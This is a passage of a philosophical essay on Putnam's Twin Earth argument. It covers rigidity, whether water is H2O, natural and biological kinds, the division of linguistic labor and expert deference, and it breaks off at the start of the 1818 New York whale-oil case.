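Twin Earth's inhabitants use "water" for XYZ, which a defender of Putnam's claim that the word is indexical might take to show that its reference shifts. Burge answered that they speak a different language. If people in another country used the sound "bachelor" for male senators, that would not make our word "bachelor" indexical. He also pointed out that a word can be rigid without being indexical, as with a name that identifies an expression by spelling it out. Using "this" to introduce a word does not make it indexical either. He did find some truth in Putnam's claim, because beliefs about particular samples usually help to fix what a natural-kind word applies to, and a person must stand in some real relation to the samples to have such beliefs.

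I think Burge's argument defeats the paraphrase with "around here" but not (2′). In (2′) the sample stays the same when the speaker travels, so (2′) also implies that the visitors are wrong. Putnam's mistake was to treat indexicality and rigidity as one feature. The word "I" is indexical because its reference changes with the speaker, but it is also rigid because when Oscar says "I might have been a sailor", he is talking about himself in every situation he considers.

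Which description is right affects how much Putnam has proved. In *World and Head*, McGinn compares "water" with "that liquid", using the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between character and content. The *character* of an indexical is the constant rule for using it, and its *content* is what the rule yields on a given occasion. If "water" works like "that liquid", Oscar and Twin Oscar share its character and differ only in its content. McGinn concludes that Putnam overstated his case and showed only that *part* of meaning is outside the head. If Burge is right, an internalist cannot use character to find a part of meaning that the twins share. The twins have two words with different meanings, and a dictionary from Twin Earth's English to ours would not translate their "water" as "water".

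### Which properties matter

Putnam defined x and y as the same liquid if and only if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties, where importance depends on our interests. Usually the important properties concern what a liquid is ultimately made of and how its parts combine to produce the features we notice. But a chemist may use "water" only for the pure compound, while a fisherman uses it for what is in Lake Michigan. We also speak of water vapour as water in the air, although it is not a liquid. Putnam even allowed that someone using XYZ as water might call it water. If animals on Mars looked exactly like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, he thought whether they were tigers would depend on the context.

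Putnam rejected a critic's claim that, in the main sense of "lemon", anything with enough of the surface features of a lemon is one. He found this sense extremely odd, since it would include a lemon-shaped machine growing on a mechanical tree. Requiring that a lemon be able to cross-breed with lemons does not help, because that condition uses the notion of a lemon that it is supposed to explain.

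Hacking thinks Putnam's appeal to interests is what most clearly separates him from Kripke, and he gives an example where structure is not what matters. Aqua regia is a mixture of one part nitric acid with three or four parts hydrochloric acid. It dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. For the alchemists who valued it, two samples were the same liquid if both dissolved gold, whatever their exact proportions. Pointing to a sample can fix the reference of "aqua regia" even if a strict believer in essences denies that a mixture is a natural kind.

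Putnam also considered what would follow if the samples had no single hidden structure. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common cause, while others turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. In 1750, nobody knew whether water had a single hidden structure. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, just as two minerals are called "jade". If the lakes had contained many different liquids that shared only their appearance, anything that looked like them would have been water. In either case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out, Oscar's and Twin Oscar's words would have had the same extension. So Putnam's verdict about the twins depends on the fact, which Oscar did not need to know, that the stuff in Earth's lakes and rivers is nearly all one substance.

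### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam thought his account applied to most nouns, including names of manufactured things, and he defended this with an example from the philosopher Rogers Albritton. Suppose we discover that all pencils are, and always have been, living things. Under the microscope we see nerves and other organs, and we watch pencils spawn and their young grow to full size. We would then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms. Since we can imagine finding this out, the meaning of the word "pencil" does not guarantee that pencils are manufactured.

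Suppose our pencils are manufactured, as we believe, and only the things that look like pencils on Twin Earth are alive. Putnam thought we would then say that the things on Twin Earth are not pencils. On this view, what counts as a pencil anywhere depends on the nature of our pencils. If ours are manufactured, then pencils are manufactured in every possible world, though we can know this only from experience. Putnam had told a similar story in 1962 about cats that turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Katz objected that there would then be no cats, and Hacking notes that Kripke would also deny that the robots were cats.

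Putnam conceded that Katz's objection is more plausible for pencils than for cats. We think we know, at least roughly, what makes something a pencil, so if the things we call pencils turned out to be alive, we might say either that pencils are alive or that there are no pencils. He also accepted that a few words, such as "hunter" (one who hunts), apply by definition.

The first half of Albritton's story supports the modest conclusion that we could be wrong about what pencils are and still be talking about pencils. Putnam's verdict that the living things on Twin Earth are not pencils is harder to justify. Ordinary pencils have no hidden structure comparable to H₂O, and Putnam's own rule for such cases is that superficial features decide. By that rule the living things might be pencils, since they look and write like them. To exclude them, he has to count being manufactured for writing as part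 of a pencil's nature, which ordinary speakers already believe it is.

### Is water H₂O?

Pure water contains more than separate H₂O molecules. Some molecules split into ions (electrically charged parts) and others join into larger clusters, in proportions that vary with temperature and pressure. Some of the hydrogen is deuterium, a form (isotope) of the element with heavier atoms. In *What is water?*, Needham (2000) asked why chemists treat so many microscopic structures as one substance rather than a family of related substances. He answered that large-scale behaviour determines what counts as a single substance, and scientists then investigate its microstructure.

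One of his tests comes from the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs. If a system contains *c* substances in *f* phases (such as solid, liquid and gas), then *c* − *f* + 2 conditions can vary independently while the phases stay in balance. For ice, liquid water and water vapour together, this gives 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so they can coexist at only one temperature and pressure, 0.01 °C and 4.58 millimetres of mercury. Material that follows this pattern is a single substance, and that temperature and pressure identify it as water. A second test uses entropy, a quantity in the theory of heat. Mixing two different substances raises entropy by a definite amount, however similar they are, but mixing two samples of the same substance does not. By this test, heavy water and ordinary water are different substances.

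Needham concluded that it is altogether implausible for a liquid to match water in every systematic large-scale test yet have a radically different microstructure. McDowell uses a similar point against Putnam, citing unpublished work by Erik Curiel. Chemists consider water's composition important because their theories connect it with properties such as viscosity, electrical resistance and specific heat. If a liquid with another composition had all the same properties, those theories would be badly wrong, and we would lose our reason for considering composition important. McDowell suspects that we would then not know what to say, and that there might be no right answer.

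This argument applies to a liquid that shares all of water's large-scale properties, whereas XYZ has to pass for water only at normal temperatures and pressures. Needham's positive view is also compatible with externalism. In 1750, Oscar knew as little about entropy and the coexistence of ice, water and vapour as he did about molecules. If such large-scale behaviour determines what his word refers to, facts he does not know still determine it.

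Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, argues that hidden structure helps fix what chemical names refer to. His case is strongest for elements. When the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier named hydrogen in the 1780s, he meant a substance that survives chemical change and whose presence explains how its compounds behave. That behavior depends mostly on the electric charge of the atom's nucleus. Lavoisier's methods collected atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, whatever their mass, so Hendry concludes that deuterium was hydrogen all along. Against LaPorte, who held that chemists *decided* to count heavy water as water, he argues that the differences between hydrogen's isotopes are unusually large. Heavy water slows some processes in living bodies by a factor of six or seven, which is enough to kill fish, while two isotopes of chlorine differ in reaction speed by about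 one percent.

Hendry agrees with Needham that water is not just a collection of H₂O molecules. It also contains ions, which carry electricity through it, so anyone who treats them as impurities must deny that water itself conducts electricity. Hendry proposes that water is the substance formed when H₂O molecules come together and interact. Some of the molecules break up in the process, as eggs do in a cake. "Water is H₂O" then makes sense if we read it as a claim about ingredients. But his argument depends on the aims of chemists, and he accepts that people used the word "water" independently of chemistry. It therefore gives only limited support to Putnam's claim about Oscar in 1750, who did not share those aims.

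In *Water is not H2O*, Weisberg (2006) doubts that chemistry can settle the extension of the everyday word "water". He argues that chemists use many finely distinguished terms, none of which matches "water", and that what counts as water depends on the context. Externalists often assume instead that the everyday kind corresponds to a single chemical kind, whose extension science can discover. Survey answers analysed by Tobia, Newman and Knobe also suggest that people apply two sets of criteria to such words. Putnam had already allowed for variation with context in 1975, but Weisberg's argument threatens the idea that we can find out which use a speaker had in mind by analysing the sample.

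### Do species have a hidden nature?

In 1970 Putnam thought that chromosomes gave lemons their essential nature. Hacking calls this the folk biology of the time and reports that chromosomes determine the lemon tree less well than people once thought. Members of one species vary widely in their genes. As Hendry explains, the philosopher John Dupré concluded that there is no single condition for belonging to a biological kind, and that the right condition depends on what biologists want to classify or explain.

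Putnam's account of samples still fits biology well. When explorers find a new insect, a committee often approves its name on the basis of five or six specimens, which end up in a museum cabinet. Other insects belong to the species if they share important properties with the specimens. Hacking lists several such properties, including the form and function of the insect's parts, its place in a family tree and, more recently, its DNA.

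But the different standards may give different answers about the same specimen. In a later essay that McDowell quotes, Putnam asked whether descent from wolves is part of the essence of dogs. He answered that it seems to be essential from an evolutionary biologist's point of view, but not from a molecular biologist's. So pointing at a dog and saying "dog" does not fix what would count as a dog in every imaginable case. This does not affect his example of elms and beeches, because the two trees differ by all of these standards.

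### What Putnam took back

Putnam gradually withdrew the claim that "water is H₂O" is true in every possible world. In an essay from around 1980, he described a world where water exists only as H₆O₃ molecules and thought we would still call it water. Hacking finds this unconvincing because H₆O₃ also has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. A more careful statement, that water consists of oxides of hydrogen in that proportion, would still be true in that world.

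Putnam went further in "Is Water Necessarily H₂O?" (1990), a reply to the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. He proposed that two things are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws of nature. Scientists found that composition explains why different substances obey different laws, so having the same composition became the test for being the same substance. The test therefore works only where the actual laws hold. Putnam concluded that the question of what it takes to be water in *all* possible worlds "makes no sense at all", and he gave up the idea of a necessity stronger than physical necessity. Line 3 of his earlier argument now covers only situations that obey our laws of nature, and "water is H₂O" is only physically necessary.

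The Twin Earth argument still works after this change, because Twin Earth is a planet in our own universe. Putnam continued to say that scientists who visited it should report that the stuff in its lakes is not water. He also continued to call the word "water" "rigid", but by this he meant only that one of its uses is to refer to whatever is the same substance as our samples.

Putnam's argument relies on a single notion of "same substance", and McDowell denies that there is one. Liquid water and water vapour are the same substance in elementary chemistry but different ones in fluid mechanics, where a fluid is identified by its mechanical properties. Putnam justified using the chemist's standard by appealing to what speakers intend. He held that people had long meant "water" to apply only to liquids with the same composition as their standard examples, even before they knew the composition.

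McDowell cites a historical case that puts this in doubt. According to the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, Aristotle used the Greek word for water both for the liquid he collected by evaporating seawater and for what he collected by evaporating wine, which was colourless, tasteless and slightly alcoholic. Putnam could say that Aristotle wrongly took the two to have the same composition. Lloyd warns against reading modern ideas of chemically pure substances into such reports, and if he is right, Aristotle made no mistake. Analysing the two liquids cannot settle who is right, because the question is what Aristotle would have counted as the same liquid.

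## What speakers, experts and the community each contribute to a word's meaning

Oscar's word "water" could be true of H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew water's chemical composition, because speakers used the word for samples of H₂O. But a city dweller can talk about elms even if nobody has ever pointed one out to him. Putnam argues that he can do this because he shares the word with other people, some of whom can recognize elms.

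### The factory and the steamship

Putnam introduced the idea with the example of gold. He compared the community to a factory where people have different jobs. Some wear gold wedding rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. Teaching the tests for gold to everyone who wears a ring or argues about the gold standard would waste effort. Even a dealer can manage without them if fakes are uncommon and experts are easy to consult.

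Some people can test for gold and others cannot, which is an ordinary division of labor. But everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", including those who cannot test for it. They use the word although they cannot reliably recognize gold, and when in doubt they rely on people who can. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labor*.

The division of linguistic labor depends on the ordinary division of labor. If only assayers ever had a reason to mention gold, only they would learn the word, and no speaker would rely on another. Some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labor. "Water" involved none before the rise of chemistry. Today every speaker can recognize water under normal conditions, but only a few could tell it from a close lookalike. Putnam expected science and specialization to create a division of linguistic labor for more and more words.

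Putnam also suggested, as a hypothesis for linguists to test, that every linguistic community has some words "whose associated 'criteria' are known only to a subset" of their users, and that everyone else can use these words only through a "structured cooperation" with the people who know the criteria. The hypothesis had already appeared in *Meaning and Reference*. He thought the interesting test would be societies with very little specialization. If some of them were exceptions, the division of linguistic labor would be a product of social evolution. If none were, one might conjecture that it is a fundamental trait of our species. Putnam offered no evidence either way, and the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, since a community would need only one healer who can recognize one herb that her neighbors only talk about.

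Putnam was surprised that nobody seemed to have pointed out the phenomenon before, though students of language in society had come close. The linguistic anthropologist Judith Irvine (1987) observed in *The Division of Labor in Language and Society* that a related idea was fundamental to her field, namely that differences in how people speak are part of how a society is organized.

Putnam summed up his view by comparing two sorts of tools. One person can use a hammer or a screwdriver, but a steamship needs a crew. He complained that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools of the first sort.

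### One word for everyone

Putnam held that an ordinary speaker who uses the word "elm" must have a *stereotype*, which is the community's conventional idea of an elm. Experts also know tests for recognizing elms, but this does not mean that they alone have the word's real meaning. "Elm" is a single word of English, and its extension, the set of trees it is true of, is the same whether a forester or a city dweller says it.

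Expert knowledge contributes to what Putnam called the "social meaning" of a word. Because some members of the community can distinguish water from its look-alikes, the community as a whole can do so through them. Even the most obscure fact about water may therefore become part of the word's social meaning, although almost none of the people who use the word know it. "Social meaning" refers to what the community knows collectively, not to a second sense of "water" that only chemists have.

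Putnam's reply to a critic supports this reading. The critic had suggested that the genetic code of lemons matters only when scientists use "lemon" as a technical term, and Putnam doubted that the word had such a technical sense. He believed at the time that a fruit must have the right genetic code to be a lemon, but he did not think that "lemon" is shorthand for a description of the code or that a speaker has to know about this requirement.

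Putnam also did not think that the ordinary speaker's word is simply vaguer than the expert's. A follower of Carnap might say that Putnam associated a blurry condition with "elm" and a botanist associates a sharp one. But Putnam had the same idea of elms as he had of beeches. If that blurry idea settled what his word "elm" applied to, then beeches would be elms when he used the word, or at least borderline elms, and they are neither. "Cooperation isn't vagueness," he wrote. He allowed that one could perhaps imagine a language in which every speaker was an expert on every topic. But social life there would be almost unimaginably different from ours, and he saw no reason to use its language as a model for understanding our own.

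### The least a speaker must know

Even if the community settles a word's extension, an individual speaker must know something about the word to count as knowing its meaning. Putnam considered a man who knows only that "tiger" applies to physical objects of some sort. The man can say "Tigers have mass" and ask "Is that a tiger?", and the word has its usual extension when he uses it. But if he points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, nobody will think he knows what the word means, and there is little point in discussing tigers with him.

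Putnam preferred to speak of *acquiring* a word rather than "knowing the meaning" of it, since the latter phrase suggests that the speaker has come to possess an item called the meaning. He set two conditions for acquiring a word. First, the speaker's use must pass muster, so that people do not say things like "He doesn't know what a tiger is." Second, the speaker's whole situation, in the world and in the linguistic community, must give the word its usual extension. The man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger fails the first condition. People on a Twin Earth where the "tigers" have a silicon-based chemistry might describe tigers exactly as we do, but they fail the second condition, because they have acquired a different word that is spelled like ours.

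To count as having acquired a word, a speaker must know its stereotype, which for "tiger" includes being a big cat and having stripes. Putnam compared this requirement to a rule of grammar. English speakers have to indicate whether they mean one lion or several, and to acquire the word "tiger" they have to learn that tigers are typically striped. Putnam described an idealized experiment to test the claim. A linguist's assistant pretends to be an adult who speaks excellent English but has never learned the word. He points to "tiger" on a page and asks people what it means. If Putnam is right, they should typically mention the stripes. They may not mention the jungle, which he thought some speakers regard as optional.

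Speakers may be required to know a stereotype even if it is not true. The stereotypical tiger has stripes, but some tigers are albino, and tigers would still be tigers if they all lost their stripes. In seventeenth-century New England, the stereotype of a witch included a pact with Satan, which helped people talk to one another about witches but not deal with the world. Most stereotypes are more accurate than this, and Putnam thought that we could hardly communicate if they were not. He gave the yellow of gold as an example of a useful inaccuracy, claiming that pure gold is nearly white and that jewelry looks yellow because of the copper in it. In fact, pure gold is yellow and copper makes it redder. His theory explains why the mistake did not matter, since it allows someone with a false belief about gold to still be talking about gold.

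A speaker can use a proper name such as "Sanders" correctly while knowing nothing about the person except that he is called that. Using "tiger" correctly requires knowing a good deal more, so Putnam agreed that concepts have a lot to do with meaning. He called stereotypes "the sole element of truth in the 'concept' theory."

How much a speaker must know varies with the word and the culture. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. They need only think of an elm as a common deciduous tree, and perhaps of molybdenum only as a metal. Putnam invented a tribe, the Cheroquoi, to show that these requirements could be different. The Cheroquoi call elms *uhaba'* and beeches *wa'arabi*, and they expect everyone to know the difference. A member who could not recognize an elm would not count as knowing *uhaba'*, just as an English speaker who had no idea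 that tigers have stripes would not count as knowing "tiger".

If "elm" and *uhaba'* are true of the same trees but require different knowledge, each is only an approximate translation of the other. A translator also has to find out which trees a word refers to. Ancient Greek has two words, *oxya* and *ptelea*, one for beeches and the other for elms. If ordinary Greeks knew as little about trees as Putnam did, a translator could question any number of them without learning which word meant which tree. The translator would have to find a Greek who could tell the trees apart.

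### Meaning in four parts

Putnam proposed describing a word's meaning with at least four components: its syntactic markers, its semantic markers, the rest of its stereotype, and its extension. He wrote out the entry for "water" on Earth and explained how the Twin Earth entry would differ. The entries for "elm" and "beech" below apply the same format to a speaker who knows as little about trees as Putnam did.

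| Word | Syntactic markers | Semantic markers | Stereotype | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "water" on Earth | mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. | H₂O, give or take impurities |
| "water" on Twin Earth | mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. | XYZ, give or take impurities |
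| "elm" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, tree | common, deciduous | elms |
| "beech" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, tree | common, deciduous | beeches |

Syntactic markers give a word's grammatical category. Semantic markers, which Putnam adapted from Katz and Fodor, are the broad categories that we use to classify all sorts of things, such as "animal", "liquid" or "period of time". They are much harder to give up than other features. It is easy to imagine a tiger without stripes, but Putnam found it very difficult to imagine that tigers might stop being animals. He kept the markers but dropped Katz and Fodor's expectation that the markers and the remaining features would together supply a condition that all and only tigers meet.

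Everything in an entry except the extension is a hypothesis about what the individual speaker knows. Writing "H₂O" in the last column only identifies the set of things Oscar's word is true of, so any other description of the same set would do equally well. It does not imply that Oscar, or anyone else in his society, knows any chemistry.

Putnam's format for describing a word's meaning has no column for the tests that experts use. He allowed that other components might be useful, so one could add such a column, but he did not. An expert and an ordinary speaker can therefore have the same entry for "elm", even though the expert knows far more about elms. This is another reason not to attribute to him the view that experts have a separate meaning.

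The format also explains why a short definition often fails. A short definition of "elm" would have to be true of exactly the elms and match what ordinary speakers know, without using the word "elm". A botanical description would be true of the right trees, but few speakers have heard it. "Common deciduous tree" matches what they know, but it is also true of beeches. Putnam used this point against Donald Davidson, who hoped to explain meaning through rules that state what each word is true of. Such a rule can give the whole meaning of a word like "and", but Putnam argued that a rule for "elm" will either repeat the word or leave out what speakers know.

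### "Beech" and "Buche"

Oscar's German is odd because his entries for "beech" and "Buche" match in all four parts, yet he may not know whether a beech is a *Buche*.

The case contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that anyone who understands two synonyms knows that they are synonyms. Putnam connected the failure of this principle with the failure of assumption (I). If understanding a word put its whole meaning into a speaker's mind, he could compare the meanings of two synonyms and see that they matched. He cannot do this if part of the meaning is a set of trees that he cannot recognize.

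Oscar's ideas of elms and beeches are the same, but he is quite sure that they are different trees. He cannot know this from his ideas of them, so he presumably learned it from other people, who speak of elms and beeches as two kinds. So Oscar often has to rely on others even to know whether two words name one kind of tree or two.

Putnam also concluded that believing something involves a representation of it, such as a sentence or whatever the brain uses instead, and that it matters which representation the believer uses. He reasoned that if "This is a beech" and "This is a Buche" express the same proposition, Oscar believes it when he thinks of it in English and has no opinion about it when he thinks of it in German.

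A follower of Frege will object that Oscar's doubt proves that "Buche" and "beech" differ in sense, since Frege treated the possibility of accepting one sentence while doubting another as a sign that they express different thoughts. But the Fregean then has to say what the difference is. Oscar associates nothing with "Buche" that he does not associate with "beech", except its sound and the language it belongs to. If these were part of a word's sense, words in different languages would hardly ever have the same sense.

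### Society and the physical world

According to Putnam, the traditional theory leaves out what society and the physical world contribute to a word's extension. The extension of "elm" depends on both, because foresters keep the word attached to certain trees, and the nature of those trees determines which other trees are elms.

The division of linguistic labor cannot explain why Oscar's word "water" and Twin Oscar's had different extensions in 1750, because neither planet had experts on its liquid. The two communities as a whole may have known exactly the same things, so only the liquids themselves can explain the difference. Oscar's community still played a part, since his samples included what his neighbors called "water" as well as what he did, but no speaker knew more than the others about how to recognize it. Putnam mentioned in passing that the case could be seen as a division of labor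 across time, with later chemists serving as the experts for earlier speakers, but he did not develop the idea.

Putnam returned to the physical environment's contribution to meaning in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In a passage that Barman quotes in *Meaning Ain't Just in the Head*, he granted that, at some stage of science, experts on Earth and Twin Earth might also give the same descriptions of entirely different things. He concluded that meaning is "interactional."

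### Do experts fix the extension or only detect it?

Putnam's remarks about experts are hard to reconcile with his remarks about samples. He wrote that when a word involves the division of linguistic labor, an average speaker acquires nothing that fixes its extension, and that only the state of the whole community fixes it. But he also held that gold is whatever has the same nature as our samples, whether or not anyone can recognize it. If the nature of the samples determines what counts as gold, it is not clear what experts contribute to fixing the word's extension.

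Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, traces the problem to an ambiguity in the word "fix". To fix the extension of "gold" may mean being able to say which things are gold, which experts can do and most of us cannot. It may also mean making "gold" true of some things and false of others. Briscoe argues that an ordinary speaker can fix the extension in this second sense without help. She need only intend the word for whatever has the same underlying structure as standard samples of gold, and the actual structure of those samples then determines what the word applies to. He concludes that the division of labor concerns recognition, not reference. He accepts that surroundings help determine what a speaker means, but denies that what she means can differ from what she understands by the word.

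He is right that Putnam moved too quickly from "she cannot tell which things are gold" to "nothing she has acquired settles which things are gold". His alternative works best for a speaker who owns a gold ring or has at least seen one. A city dweller who has only heard of elms has no sample. The city dweller's standard has to be something like "the trees that people around here call 'elm'", so other people help supply the standard, even if they do not decide which trees meet it.

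The philosopher Jerry Fodor also thought that reliance on experts has less to do with meaning than it seems. *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) begins with a difficulty for his own theory, which explained the content of a thought by its reliable connection with things in the world. According to a LINGUIST List review of the book, the problem is that a person who cannot tell elms from beeches seems to be in the same state when he thinks of either, so the expert's ability, not his own, determines whether his thoughts are true. Fodor answered that we use experts as instruments, which he jokingly called capitalist exploitation rather than a Marxist division of labor. A person who cannot see whether a liquid is an acid can use litmus paper, and a person who cannot see whether a tree is an elm can use a botanist. Either way, his thoughts are connected with the right things.

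In cognitive science, Andrade-Lotero, Ortiz-Duque and colleagues (2022) similarly treat the division of linguistic labor as a way for a person's mind to extend beyond the head, by leaving some of the work of understanding to other people (*The division of linguistic labor for offloading conceptual understanding*).

The comparison with litmus paper makes experts much less mysterious, because it treats a botanist as one of many ways to find out about trees. But it does not explain how Oscar finds the right instrument. He needs one that detects elms and not beeches, and he cannot pick it by looking at the trees. He has to ask around for someone who knows about "elms", and the answer helps him only if the word already means the same for him as for the people he asks.

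### When the people who know make mistakes

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans divided the people who use a proper name into two groups. *Producers* have dealings with the person and know him by that name, while *consumers* have only heard of him. Consumers can use the name to talk about him, but only producers can add to what the community knows from their own encounters with him, and their dealings keep the name attached to one person. The distinction also fits "elm". Its producers would not have to be scientists, since they would include foresters, gardeners and nursery owners as well as botanists. McKinsey's *Understanding proper names* uses the label "social practice theories" for views on which a shared practice determines what a name refers to.

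*The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* (2020) argues that when Evans applied Putnam's idea to names, he kept a principle of discrimination that Putnam rejected. Roughly, the principle is that a person can think about something only if he can distinguish it from other things. If it is true, we can doubt that a consumer's thoughts are about elms rather than beeches, even if his words are. Putnam's comparison of language to a steamship was meant to free us from such requirements, since a sailor can help to run a ship without being able to do everyone else's job.

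If a forester calls a beech an elm, he is wrong, and the extension of "elm" stays the same. But persistent mistakes can change what a word refers to. Evans's example was "Madagascar", which was once a local name for a part of mainland Africa. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, and later speakers followed him. Today it refers to the island, although Polo meant to use the name as the local people did.

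Kripke replied that names have a "predominantly social character". Speakers normally intend to use a name as they received it, but here their present intention to talk about the island outweighs the distant connection with local usage. He left the details for later work, and in 1986 he discussed naming and Putnam's thesis together in *A Problem in the Theory of Reference*. Kripke's explanation is incomplete, because Polo intended both to follow local usage and to talk about the island, and his intentions alone do not determine which intention should take priority.

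Something similar could happen to "elm". Suppose foresters, nursery owners and seed sellers all began to confuse the two trees, and everyone called beeches "elms" for two centuries. "Elm" would then plausibly refer to beeches, even if nobody had meant to change it. No one has given an exact rule for when a long run of mistakes becomes a new use. If this is right, Briscoe's distinction needs a qualification. An expert who examines a tree only detects whether it is an elm, but over generations the habits of the people who deal with the trees help determine which trees the word refers to.

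### Who counts as an expert?

Many philosophers describe the division of linguistic labor in terms of *deference*, a speaker's readiness to let others settle how a word applies. In the usual version, as a professor in the dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) states it, most of us cannot tell a beech from an elm, but our words are meaningful because we defer to people who can. Some philosophers go further and build deference into the ordinary speaker's concept, so that "elm" means something like "the tree that experts call 'elm'".

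In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Putnam's 1975 essay does not appeal to *semantic deference*, the wish to refer to whatever the experts refer to. The word "deference" does not occur in the essay. Putnam wrote that ordinary speakers can *rely* on people who can recognize gold, and Cappelen and Deutsch take this to be the everyday reliance of anyone who wants to learn whether a ring is gold, rather than semantic deference. They are right about the essay, but in a later passage that Briscoe quotes, Putnam claimed that "semantic deference" between laypeople and experts "has everything to do with fixing the reference" of "gold" in ordinary speech.

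Cappelen and Deutsch also ask who the experts are supposed to be. Their example is medical, but the same problem arises with elms. A Chinese botanist may know everything about elms without knowing any English, and it is hard to see how she could settle what an English word means. A linguist who knows everything about the word "elm" may be unable to recognize the tree. Even a botanist who speaks English and is a leading authority on elms might use the English word carelessly, perhaps because she always uses the Latin name. To exclude her, we would have to require that experts use "elm" correctly, and then we could not also say that the experts determine what correct use is.

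Cappelen and Deutsch add cases in which people refer successfully although they defer to no expert, or to the wrong people:

- A person may trust a religious guru over the doctors and still use the name of a disease for that disease.
- Some words have no experts. People talk about tallness without any authority on who is tall.
- Experts may disappear. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If it had crashed, the rest of us could still have used the word "quotation" to talk about quotation.
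- A rebel may regard experts as part of an unjust social order and refuse to defer to them, but this does not change what his words refer to.

The cases are modeled on Kripke's argument that people can refer to the mathematician Gödel even if they know little about him or have false beliefs about him. They make it very hard to maintain that an ordinary speaker's concept of an elm includes deference to experts. Kripke had made a related point against P. F. Strawson, who thought that a speaker can borrow an identifying description from the person who told him the name. Kripke objected that the speaker may not remember who that was.

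Cappelen and Deutsch extend the criticism to Kripke. He required that a speaker who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Without that intention, the speaker might be giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form this intention. When Alfred complains that his neighbors' baby, Alpha, keeps him awake, he is plainly talking about Alpha. They conclude that, at most, a speaker must not be giving the name a new use.

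These arguments are less effective against Putnam's own thesis, which was about what the *community* can do, not each speaker's attitude. A rebel's word "elm" may refer to elms because other people maintain the practice he takes part in. But Putnam also wrote that we could hardly use a word like "elm" if no one had a way of recognizing elms. The flight that might have crashed is a partial counterexample, and so is the word "COVID", which people used before anyone could recognize every case. Perhaps Putnam needs only the weaker claim that some people must at some time be able to recognize enough clear cases to bring a word into use.

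### Experts on fruit

Botanists who disagree about whether a tree is an elm can examine it further, but some disagreements about what a word applies to can't be settled that way. Jeff Engelhardt's *Linguistic labor and its division* argues that philosophers have misunderstood the division of linguistic labor because nearly all of their examples are scientific words. He uses the word "fruit", which has different experts in different settings. For botanists, a fruit is a ripened ovary with its accessory parts, so tomatoes, eggplants and almonds are fruits. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for the purpose of import duties. A 2001 European Union directive counts tomatoes, carrots and sweet potatoes as fruit for its own purposes. Diners use the word differently again, so a botanist who had learned English only at work might order a fruit salad expecting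 eggplant, and her companion would have to correct her.

Engelhardt concludes that these are several words with one spelling, and that to use them competently a speaker must know whom to ask about each. He uses the example against the American philosopher Sally Haslanger, who extends Putnam's account of samples to social categories such as "parent". On her view, a word applies to its standard examples and to everything else of the most objective type they belong to. But botanists, judges and diners could all give apples, oranges and bananas as standard examples of fruit. If the standard examples and their most objective type settled what a word applies to, their words would all apply to the same things. Engelhardt admits that Haslanger could amend her view, for example by letting legal words pick out legal types.

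The example also shows that whether experts fix an extension or detect it depends on the word. A botanist's account of fruit has to fit the plants, and other botanists accept it if it is better than its rivals. The court's ruling decided how officials were to treat tomatoes rather than discovering a legal property they lacked. It counted because of the office the judges held, not because they knew the most about vegetables, and the same statement from a grocer would have had no legal effect. Everyday usage falls in between, since cooks and diners follow the custom and, by following it, keep it going.

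In Engelhardt's own account, doing linguistic labor means setting a norm for how people may apply a word. Communities differ in whom they let do this and on what grounds. A village may let an elder decide what counts as a good omen, and its people may think either that the elder detects good omens or that the elder's word makes them good omens. For scientific words, speakers accept a further norm, that correct use depends on the kind of thing itself, even when experts currently say otherwise. This norm explains why Archimedes could have been wrong about a piece of metal in a way that the Supreme Court could not be wrong about the legal status of tomatoes. It does not settle which kind determines correct use when a specimen belongs to several, which is the difficulty that dogs and their ancestry raised for Putnam.

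In *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* ("DoLL" stands for division of linguistic labor), Engelhardt makes the political criticism that philosophers imagine communities without oppression, and that this distorts their view of which meanings a real community has. Putnam's factory is such a community, since people there hold different jobs but no one has to fight to be heard. Putnam's argument about elms would still hold in a less harmonious factory, because it requires only that some people can recognize the trees and that others share the word with them. The criticism matters more for words like "fruit" in a tariff law, where people get the authority to decide what the word covers from their office rather than from knowing more.

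## When experts and ordinary speakers apply a word differently

If Putnam is right, ordinary speakers should defer to experts who discover the hidden structure of a kind and take back what they said before, as he expected Archimedes to do about the metal that only looked like gold. Speakers have sometimes done this and sometimes ignored the experts. In one case, the experts settled the matter by a vote.

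Ordinary speakers' refusal to follow the experts does not by itself refute Putnam, because he accepted that natural-kind words have senses besides the main one. His example was someone who asks "did you see the lemon?" about a plastic lemon.

Suppose people keep using a word for something after experts have told them that it does not apply. They may be wrong, because the word has one meaning and the experts can tell what it covers. They may be using an ordinary sense that differs from the experts' technical sense. The word's meaning may never have determined whether it applies in this case, so the community has to choose. Or both sides may agree on the facts and disagree about how people ought to use the word.

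### Whale oil in New York, 1818

New York State required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil on sale, to protect buyers from contaminated oil. An inspector could collect a penalty of $25 for every barrel that missed inspection. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that nobody had inspected, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued him in the Mayor's Court of New York City. Judd replied that whale oil is not fish oil.

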